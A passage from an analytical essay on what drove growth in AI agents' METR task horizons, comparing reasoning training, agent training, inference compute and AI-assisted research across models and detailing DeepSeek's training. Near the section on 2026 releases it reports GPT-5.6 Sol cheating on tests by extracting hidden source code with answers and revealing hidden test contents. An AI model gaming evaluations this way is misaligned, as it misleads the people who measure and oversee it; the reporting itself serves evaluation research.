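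So task horizons also grew faster in 2024 among models without long chains of thought. This could have come from better pretraining data, or from reinforcement learning that used code but didn't produce long reasoning. Some of that reinforcement learning may have been agent training. Towards the end of the period, distillation from the first reasoning models could also have contributed. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data can't show whether the trend lasted.

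The early improvement weakens the case for attributing all of the faster growth to reasoning training. But the jump in September 2024 is hard to explain without reasoning training. In Epoch AI's data, o1-preview scored 135.8, almost six points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model.

### Base capability times reasoning capability

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, divided the growth between two sources with an explicit model. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, write the task horizon h of a model released on date d as

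h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · k · r(d))

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂), r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

Here b is base capability and r is reasoning capability. The switch k is 1 if the model has had reasoning training and its thinking is turned on, and 0 otherwise. γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's regression. Each capability rises exponentially at first, grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point and then levels off.

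Because the two capabilities multiply, one can sustain growth as the other slows down. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spaced evenly in time, grows exponentially until the first inflection. Its growth rate then falls as one component after another levels off, and the product is flat after the last one does. On this account, a long exponential trend may consist of gains from separate inventions that each levelled off, and it continues only if another invention arrives.

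Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, two months after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning capability at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. The model's mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve and 2,875 for a version in which both capabilities grow exponentially. They caution that the comparison is not rigorous, because they measured the errors on the data used for fitting, their model has more parameters, and the curves were optimised for different objectives. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as an established forecast.

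The model provides less evidence about the causes of growth than its separate terms for base and reasoning capability might suggest. The most recent non-reasoning model in the data is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the inflection in base capability comes a month after the last direct observation of base capability. After that, the data contain only the product of the two capabilities, and the assumed shape of the curves determines how much is attributed to each. The model has no term for agent training. Any gains from agent training in the horizons of reasoning models after 2024 would mostly count as reasoning capability, because r(d) can absorb any improvement that only those models share.

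Measurements from 2026 allow a test of the plateau. Besides the two-part model, Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to the same horizons, with an inflection on 6 June 2025. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. On version 1.0 of the tasks, METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after. Half the ceiling should lie between these two values, so the ceiling should be no more than about four hours and 36 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, had already reached four hours and 49 minutes on the same version.

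Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours on version 1.1. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that the long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her own median forecast was 24 hours. Two months into the year, the record was already about half her forecast. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the ceiling of the single curve.

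The two-part model is harder to test because it allowed growth until the middle of the year. After 6 June 2026, r(d) could at most double, and b(d) could grow by less because it was past its own midpoint. The horizon would therefore stay below four times its value on that date, and growth should have been slowing for months by METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's summary of the update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The predicted slowdown has not appeared on tasks with checkable answers.

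The idea of successive sources of growth could still be right even though the forecast failed. Ge and colleagues say that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would extend the trend, and agent training could be one. Reasoning training might also have had more growth left to contribute than the fit implied, which would keep the horizon rising too.

### Buying longer horizons with inference compute

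Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that most of the recent gains came from letting models use more inference compute, with a smaller share from training them to use the same amount better. Developers pay for a training run once, but inference costs money every time the model does a task. If Ord is right, horizons can grow this way only until an agent costs as much as the person it would replace.

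Greenblatt replies that running an agent can cost more either because its tasks are longer or because it uses more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose an agent costs $1 to run on a one-hour task for which a person would charge $100, and its successor costs $8 to run on an eight-hour task for which a person would charge $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 1% of the human cost. If the successor had cost $80, it would have used ten times as much compute relative to the human cost, and the extra compute could explain some of the longer horizon. Only this second kind of increase supports Ord's argument. Much of the growth in spending may be a result of longer horizons rather than their cause.

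Comparing old and new models at the same fraction of human cost would settle this. A single horizon for each model isn't enough for that comparison, because it doesn't show how the horizon changes with the budget. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally, is based on questions that the model answers without taking any actions.

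Even a clean comparison could not fully separate the effects of inference compute and training, because part of the apparent gain from inference compute comes from the training that made the extra compute useful. An early GPT model would have gained little from writing another 50,000 tokens, but reasoning training teaches a model to use those tokens to check and revise its work. Agent training can likewise teach a model to make good use of several hundred tool calls.

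### AI systems that speed up AI research

A further cause appeared after the change of 2024. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had staff work at Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

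The public evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the growth rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

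METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

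Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the share. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, quadrupling the labour would slightly more than double progress, since 4^0.55 is about 2.1. But a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute as a separate cause, AI's share falls below 50%. One could object that the company would not have bought as much compute without the AI, so some of the effect of that compute should be credited to AI. The shares depend on the choice of counterfactual, as they do for reasoning and agent training.

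Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that research labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because labour is only one input and each improvement is harder to find than the last. She considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

AI research assistants cannot explain the faster growth that began in 2024, because METR's baseline starts in March of that year and so already consists largely of that growth. They also affect horizons mainly by improving training, rather than as a separate cause. AI systems that write environments or run experiments could improve both reasoning training and agent training. A rise in horizons during 2026 may therefore be faster because of AI research assistants, while its immediate cause is still one of these two kinds of training.

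### What release dates can't separate

Suppose that the logarithm of the task horizon depends on the amounts of reasoning training R, agent training A and inference compute I that went into the best models at time t:

log₂ h(t) = c + ρR(t) + αA(t) + ιI(t)

The aim is to estimate ρ, α and ι, the effects of one unit of R, A and I on the horizon. If I stays fixed and R and A each grow by one unit a year, the horizon doubles ρ + α times a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings a year, which fits ρ = 3 and α = 0.3 exactly as well as ρ = 0.3 and α = 3. More years of the same pattern would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate ρ from α. If the two kinds of training also reinforce each other, the equation needs another term, which is even harder to estimate from release dates.

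Timing helps distinguish possible causes only when they arrive at different times. AI-assisted research came too late to explain the faster growth in 2024, and the jump in ECI at o1-preview was too sudden to be explained by a gradual improvement in data. But since late 2024, almost every record-setting model has had more reasoning training, more reinforcement learning of other kinds and a larger inference budget than its predecessors. To separate ρ from α, R and A have to vary independently, which means comparing models released at about the same time that had much of one kind of training and little of the other.

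## Model releases in which reasoning skill and task horizon came apart

Developers of closed models disclose little about training, but they emphasize different enough things at launch to make some releases worth comparing. If reasoning training produced most of the growth in horizons, the better reasoner of two models released close together should usually have the longer horizon. The table compares METR's horizons with developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. All the horizons are from version 1.0 of METR's suite, because version 1.1 leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

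| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 30 | 5 | 65% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 41 | 6 | 76% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 94 | 21 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 86 | 21 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 40 | 9 | 86% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 109 | 15 | 88% |
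| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 138 | 27 | 86% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 173 | 32 | – |

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with software benchmarks only, so it has no science score here.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a chain of thought. Anthropic presented its October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly as an advance in agentic coding and tool use, and released it with a trial feature for operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Unlike o1, the upgraded model did not write a long chain of thought.

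On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16% of the problems and o1 solved more than 70%, according to their developers. Yet o1's horizon was only 1.4 times as long as Claude's in version 1.0 of METR's estimates. In version 1.1 it was 1.9 times as long, at 38 minutes compared with 20. Both ratios are within the estimates' usual uncertainty of about a factor of two either way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, both developers reported scores of about 49%.

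The earlier o1-preview solved nearly three times as many of the contest problems as Claude, but its horizon was shorter in version 1.0, at 22 minutes to Claude's 30, and about the same in version 1.1. METR had given both OpenAI models special harnesses, which if anything favoured them.

The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a measured horizon of 19 minutes in version 1.0 and 11 minutes in version 1.1. Anthropic's upgraded model, released four months later, had a horizon 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, while its GPQA score was about six points higher. Something other than long written reasoning lengthened the horizon, and agent training is the most likely candidate given what Anthropic chose to advertise. But Anthropic did not say how much reinforcement learning either model had, or whether they shared a base model. Better pretraining data, or reinforcement learning on code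 with short answers, could have had the same effect.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4

Of the three models released between April and June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest science score but less than half the horizon of either o3 or Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest science score and roughly the same horizon as o3. Gemini's estimated horizon of 40 minutes is below METR's 95% intervals for o3 (48 to 165 minutes) and Claude Opus 4 (44 to 144 minutes), but Gemini's estimate has its own margin of error, so the true values could still be close.

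OpenAI said it trained o3 through reinforcement learning to use tools and to decide when to use them. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4 for coding agents and for work lasting several hours, but disclosed very little about how it trained the model. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models mentions reinforcement learning in environments that require several actions and tool use, so Google did not do reasoning training alone. At most, Gemini had less agent training than its rivals, or a less effective kind.

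A poor fit with METR's harness probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's short horizon. When METR moved its evaluations to different software, it ran five models on the same set of old tasks in both setups. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes (17%), and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes (34%). The harness would have had to affect Gemini much more than this to explain a gap of more than a factor of two. Gemini also scored lower on SWE-bench Verified, where each company chose its own setup. Google reported about 60% for a single attempt, against 69% for o3 and 73% for Claude Opus 4. Still, a model can have trouble with several harnesses for the same reason, and there is less public evidence about where Gemini's attempts went wrong. METR's *Evaluation reports* include one on o3, written in partnership with OpenAI, but none on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

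Google closed the gap in five months. In version 1.0, the horizon of Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor was less than half of o3's. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a horizon of three hours and 57 minutes in version 1.1, about twice that of o3. The science score rose from 86% to 92% over the same five months, a modest gain even allowing for how little room was left to improve. Google heavily advertised the new model's agentic coding, but it had also trained a new base model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from agent training.

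### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI said that for Grok 4 it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It had widened the training problems from mathematics and code to other subjects with checkable answers, and had trained the model to use a code interpreter and web search. OpenAI said less about GPT-5's training, but told software developers that the model could reliably carry out long chains of tool calls and that it had trained the model on real coding tasks.

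Grok 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in science, but GPT-5's horizon was 1.3 times as long. METR's intervals ran from 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. A difference this small can't support any conclusion about training. Removing failures that looked spurious would have raised GPT-5's horizon to about 161 minutes, which still wouldn't be enough to support one.

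Grok 4 came out three months after o3, following an enormous investment in reinforcement learning, and its horizon was 16% longer than o3's. That fits Greenblatt's observation that progress in 2025 came without very large jumps. If the amount of reinforcement learning mattered regardless of the tasks, Grok 4 should have done better. The obvious explanation is that practice on self-contained questions, even with a search tool, helps software agents less than practice on software does. But xAI may also have started from a weaker base model or used its compute less efficiently. METR published no horizon for Grok 3, so there is no way to measure how much the extra training lengthened the horizon of xAI's own models.

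Grok 4 also looks less reliable than its 50% horizon suggests. Its horizon at an 80% success rate was 15 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4 and almost twice Grok 4's figure for GPT-5. A model that can do some hard tasks but fails some easier ones would produce this pattern, and better agent training might fix it. However, 80% horizons depend heavily on the fitted curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve could increase recent models' 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

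### General models and their Codex siblings

OpenAI's Codex models are versions of its general models for software engineering, so comparing the two should come closest to isolating the effect of extra agent training. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real software work, such as writing and reviewing proposed code changes, and taught it to compress its own history so it could keep working on a task beyond the limit of its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). METR has no horizon for GPT-5.1, the nearest general model, so the comparison here is with GPT-5.

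In version 1.0, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 25% longer than GPT-5's, with an interval of 81 to 411 minutes. In version 1.1 it was 11% longer, at 237 minutes compared with 214. METR's reports on the two models are 104 days apart. According to METR, horizons in version 1.1 had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have been about 1.7 times as long as GPT-5's. GPT-5.2, a general model, was released in December 2025, a month after the specialized GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon was six hours and 34 minutes, two thirds longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

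The next Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, had a horizon of six hours and 30 minutes, practically the same as GPT-5.2's. METR first published both figures before it corrected its statistical error in March, so they are at least comparable with each other.

The pairs don't really test whether agent training has little effect. OpenAI said that the reasoning model underlying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had itself been trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics and research, so the general models had probably had plenty of agent training, and the Codex versions only somewhat more. METR's results would also miss some of what the extra training taught, because few of its tasks need more text than fits in one context window and none gives credit for a good code review. OpenAI also designed the Codex models to work in its own harness, and testing them in a different one may have lowered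 their results. The Codex pairs do suggest that by late 2025, more practice on software engineering no longer produced a large increase in horizon by itself.

### Releases in 2026

METR published horizons for three leading models from early 2026 after its March correction, all in version 1.1:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 91% |
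| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 93% |

As in 2025, the model with the longest horizon has the lowest science score. But a three-point difference on a nearly saturated test is almost no evidence of which model reasons better, and the horizon estimates are hardly more certain. The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the estimates for both other models, and Cotra writes that it is very hard to tell capabilities apart at this level. METR's alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The ranking also depends on the required success rate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has the longest horizon at 80%.

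After that, the suite no longer produced usable figures for the strongest models. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "likely at least 16 hours", the most the suite can measure. METR's measurements page later listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so several useful comparisons can't be made here.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's task horizon hard to measure. In its evaluation before the model's release in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours when these attempts are counted as failures and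 more than 270 hours when they are counted as successes. METR considers none of the values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Whether cheating is scored as failure or success, the resulting horizon isn't comparable with those of models that cheat less. Scoring it as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR adds that the wording of a harness's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on training alone.

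The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues allow somewhat longer horizons to be measured again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is of limited use for comparing reasoning training with agent training, because every leading developer now does a great deal of both.

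### Practice on tasks like METR's

All these comparisons assume that a longer horizon means a more capable agent, rather than one that has just practised on tasks like METR's. *How to game the METR plot* challenges this assumption, partly because so few tasks determine the result. During 2025 the best models' horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of these tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning engineering, which OpenAI had publicly named as targets for its Codex models. Developers want models that are good at such work anyway, so they could raise their models' horizons this way without intending to.

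Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon shows how much the choice of task topics can matter. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it failed all the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly cybersecurity contests. The essay speculates that Anthropic had avoided training the model on a skill that could help attackers. If so, the horizon understated the model's general ability as an agent, and an equally capable model trained on that skill would have scored higher.

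Small differences in success rate also produce large differences in horizon. A commenter on the essay noted that o3 succeeded on about 66% of METR's tasks overall, GPT-5 on 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate is only nine percentage points higher than o3's, but its horizon in version 1.0 is three times as long. Most of the gaps between the paired models above therefore reflect different results on a handful of tasks, and a developer's choice of training exercises could plausibly explain several of those results.

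METR's change of suite is some evidence against the narrowest form of the objection, that developers practised on close copies of the original tasks. If they had, their models should have done worse once METR added new tasks and removed some that were confusing or easy to exploit, but the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all rose. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, also makes little difference to most models. However, every added task came from HCAST, like most of the longer tasks in the original suite, so a developer who had trained broadly on cybersecurity and machine learning exercises would have been just as well prepared for the new tasks.

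The Codex models are also evidence against the objection, at least as an explanation of large gains. OpenAI trained them specifically for software work, yet their task horizons were barely longer than those of its general models. If training on similar material easily lengthened task horizons, the Codex models should have gained more, unless GPT-5 had already received most of the same training.

A more direct test was inconclusive. A researcher had GPT-5.4 grade each of METR's tasks on about 25 properties, including whether the task resembled the usual training material for AI models. The researcher then checked whether four recent models did better on the tasks resembling that material than would be expected from how long the tasks take humans, and found little or no sign that they did. However, the grades were crude, and METR's tasks may all be so close to the training material that there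 was little variation to detect. The researcher still thinks that familiarity explains much of why agents' performance is so uneven.

METR has found horizons growing exponentially in other domains too, though at very different absolute levels, which would be surprising if developers were only getting better at one suite of tasks. But it has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program checks the result. Newsroom America describes a similar gap in the November update, where models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agent training with automatic rewards could produce this pattern, with real gains across many kinds of work that a program can check and much smaller gains elsewhere. Measuring how much a model's horizon depends on familiar tasks would require knowing which tasks it trained on, and the makers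 of closed models don't publish them.

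## DeepSeek: reasoning training first, agent training later

The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses much more about its training than the makers of closed models. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, in December 2024. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model. R1 had a lot of reasoning training and could not use tools, so comparing it with V3 is the closest public test of what reasoning training alone does for an agent. DeepSeek added agent training to its later models.

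### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first giving it any examples of good responses to imitate. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. Each attempt then received a weight

A = (r − m) / s

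where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all 16 attempts. If four of the 16 are correct and format plays no role, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than a success on an easy one.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write longer responses, check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to about 65,000 tokens after 8,200 steps, response length and accuracy both jumped.

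R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and followed instructions poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
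| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| 1. Imitating a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 1534 | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 1687 | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| 3. Imitating a mix of reasoning, writing and software data | 78.1% | 1746 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then also on general requests (R1) | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% | 53.3% |

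The problems for reinforcement learning included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Another 8,000 were real bugs from GitHub, each with a description, the faulty code and failing tests. R1 had no terminal to investigate these bugs in, so training on them counts as reasoning training, as with the calendar bug pasted into a prompt. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

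R1 improved on V3 much more in programming contests than in software engineering. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* compares DeepSeek's published scores for the two models. R1 was 30 percentage points ahead on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 38 percentile points ahead on Codeforces. It was only seven points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and three points ahead on Aider-Polyglot. The seven-point gap implies that V3 scored about 42% on SWE-bench Verified. R1-Zero was therefore hardly better than V3 at fixing real bugs, even though it was already nearly as good as R1 at contest mathematics.

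### METR's measurements

METR also ran both models as agents. On a suite of 76 tasks, R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's was slightly under 33. METR called R1 only marginally better and was surprised that its chain of thought had helped so little. R1 was also only marginally better than V3 on the machine learning problems in RE-Bench.

In June 2025, METR tested both models again on a larger suite, along with newer versions of each and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. All six models used Triframe, a harness that, like the one METR had built for o1, plans and votes on commands.

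| Model | Release | Token budget | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 2 million | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 2 million | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2 million | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 8 million | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 | 52% |
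| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 2 million | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8 million | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 | 54% |

Here R1's horizon is 1.46 times V3's, compared with 1.06 times in the earlier report. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the first gain equals just under four months of progress and the second less than three weeks. R1-0528's horizon is 1.35 times V3-0324's. At an 80% success rate, R1's horizon is only 12% longer than V3's, and R1-0528's is shorter than V3-0324's. The intervals overlap heavily, so none of these differences is certain.

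The 50% horizons may also exaggerate the gain. All four DeepSeek horizons are on or just above the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. The average scores avoid this problem, and R1's is 4.6 points higher than V3's, while Qwen2.5's is 5.9 points higher than Qwen2's. Neither Qwen model writes a long chain of thought, so an ordinary update three months after Qwen2 raised the average slightly more than R1's reasoning training did.

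METR pointed out that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared to gain much more than R1 did. In the June data, its horizon is 2.4 times that of GPT-4o. But METR tested GPT-4o in its basic harness and o1-preview in one built for it, whereas V3 and R1 both used Triframe. Some of o1-preview's advantage could therefore come from its harness, since METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that V3 did poorly in the basic harness and significantly better in Triframe. OpenAI may also have given o1-preview some practice with tools, or started from a better base model.

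### Was the comparison fair to R1?

DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 partly on the output of an R1-type model, so V3 is not a clean baseline. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the same kind of distillation raised the score of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If V3 gained about as much, its horizon would have been somewhat shorter without distillation, and reasoning training would account for more of the growth.

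This correction is probably small. Even after distillation, V3 trailed R1 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench, about five times what V2.5 gained from distillation. If better reasoning about code readily lengthened horizons, that gap should have produced a clear difference between the two agents.

R1's poor tool use is a more serious objection. Sometimes it wrote a tool call in its chain of thought and then made up the result. It also returned no command, or several at once, when METR had asked for exactly one. It often could not debug its own failing code, even after several attempts. V3 had similar trouble, sometimes repeating the same failed action many times. METR speculated that even basic agent training could significantly improve either model.

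These failures are a fair part of the test if the question is what reasoning training achieves alone, because a developer who skipped agent training would have a model with the same weaknesses. But R1 is weak evidence of how much reasoning training adds to a model that already uses tools well. In the invented example, R1 measures the increase from 10 minutes to 15, but not the increase from 30 to 120. Kimi K2 is better suited to measuring the second increase because it had agent training before long reasoning.

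The harness may also have held R1 back. METR spent less than a week adapting it to R1 for the first report and about one workday per model for the second. To shorten the conversation history, METR removed R1's earlier reasoning, so R1 chose each action without access to its reasons for the previous ones. METR found that its changes to the harness, including this one, improved R1's results on practice tasks, but DeepSeek later concluded that discarding the reasoning makes a model reason through the whole problem again before each tool call. Triframe's plans and votes may also have given V3 some of the benefit that R1 had gained from training.

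A better harness might well have widened the gap between R1 and V3, but the harness is unlikely to be the only reason the gap was small. R1's gain was also modest in DeepSeek's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, which did not use METR's harness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering, and they attribute this to the lack of reinforcement learning on such tasks.

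The difference in token budgets matters less because, although R1 could use four times as many tokens as V3, METR expected a larger budget to help V3 only a little. The 8,000 GitHub bugs, if anything, make reasoning training look more useful for software agents than it would have looked with only mathematics and contest problems.

With all this taken into account, reasoning training alone probably lengthened V3's horizon by less than a factor of two, a small gain given how much the model's contest results had improved. In the same June data, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, had a horizon of 92 minutes, more than three times R1's.

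### Building tasks for agent training

METR's June report predates DeepSeek's agent-trained models, so the comparisons from here on use benchmark scores instead of horizons. The first of these models was V3.1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives few details about it, but says that its last version had the same post-training strategy as V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025. V3.2-Exp's agent training covered only code and search, so V3.1's presumably did too.

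For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. Starting from one base model, it trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logic, agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks. It then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs, followed by thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests together.

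The agent training used about 85,000 tasks, roughly as many as R1 had reasoning problems:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code repositories |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real Jupyter notebooks |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic |

DeepSeek built the repair tasks from millions of GitHub issues paired with the code changes that resolved them. An AI agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

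For search, one agent explored obscure subjects on the web and wrote questions about them. Several other agents tried to answer the questions, and another checked the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if its reference answer was correct and every attempted answer was wrong, which removed questions the models could already answer easily.

For the general tasks, DeepSeek had to create the environments as well. Starting from a category such as travel planning, an agent collected data from the internet, stored them in a database and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solved it using only those tools and one that checked the solution. Next it made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek discarded any task that V3.2 failed in all 100 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it never completes. This left 4,417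 tasks in 1,827 environments.

One of the general tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller can spend on meals and tickets that day. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes many lookups, but a short program can check a proposed plan instantly. On a sample of 50 general tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%.

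DeepSeek also had to teach the model to reason and use tools in the same attempt, because its existing examples showed only one or the other. It began by instructing the model to call tools while thinking. The model did this only occasionally, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek also stopped deleting the model's reasoning after each tool call.

### Practice on code and search did not carry over

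Liu and colleagues tested whether the model learned anything from the general tasks that it did not learn from practice on code and search. They trained V3.2, as it stood before reinforcement learning, on the synthetic general tasks alone, with thinking turned off to exclude the effect of a long chain of thought. They compared the result with the starting model and with V3.2-Exp on three tests of tool use. One was τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The other two, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, require agents to work with a variety of software services.

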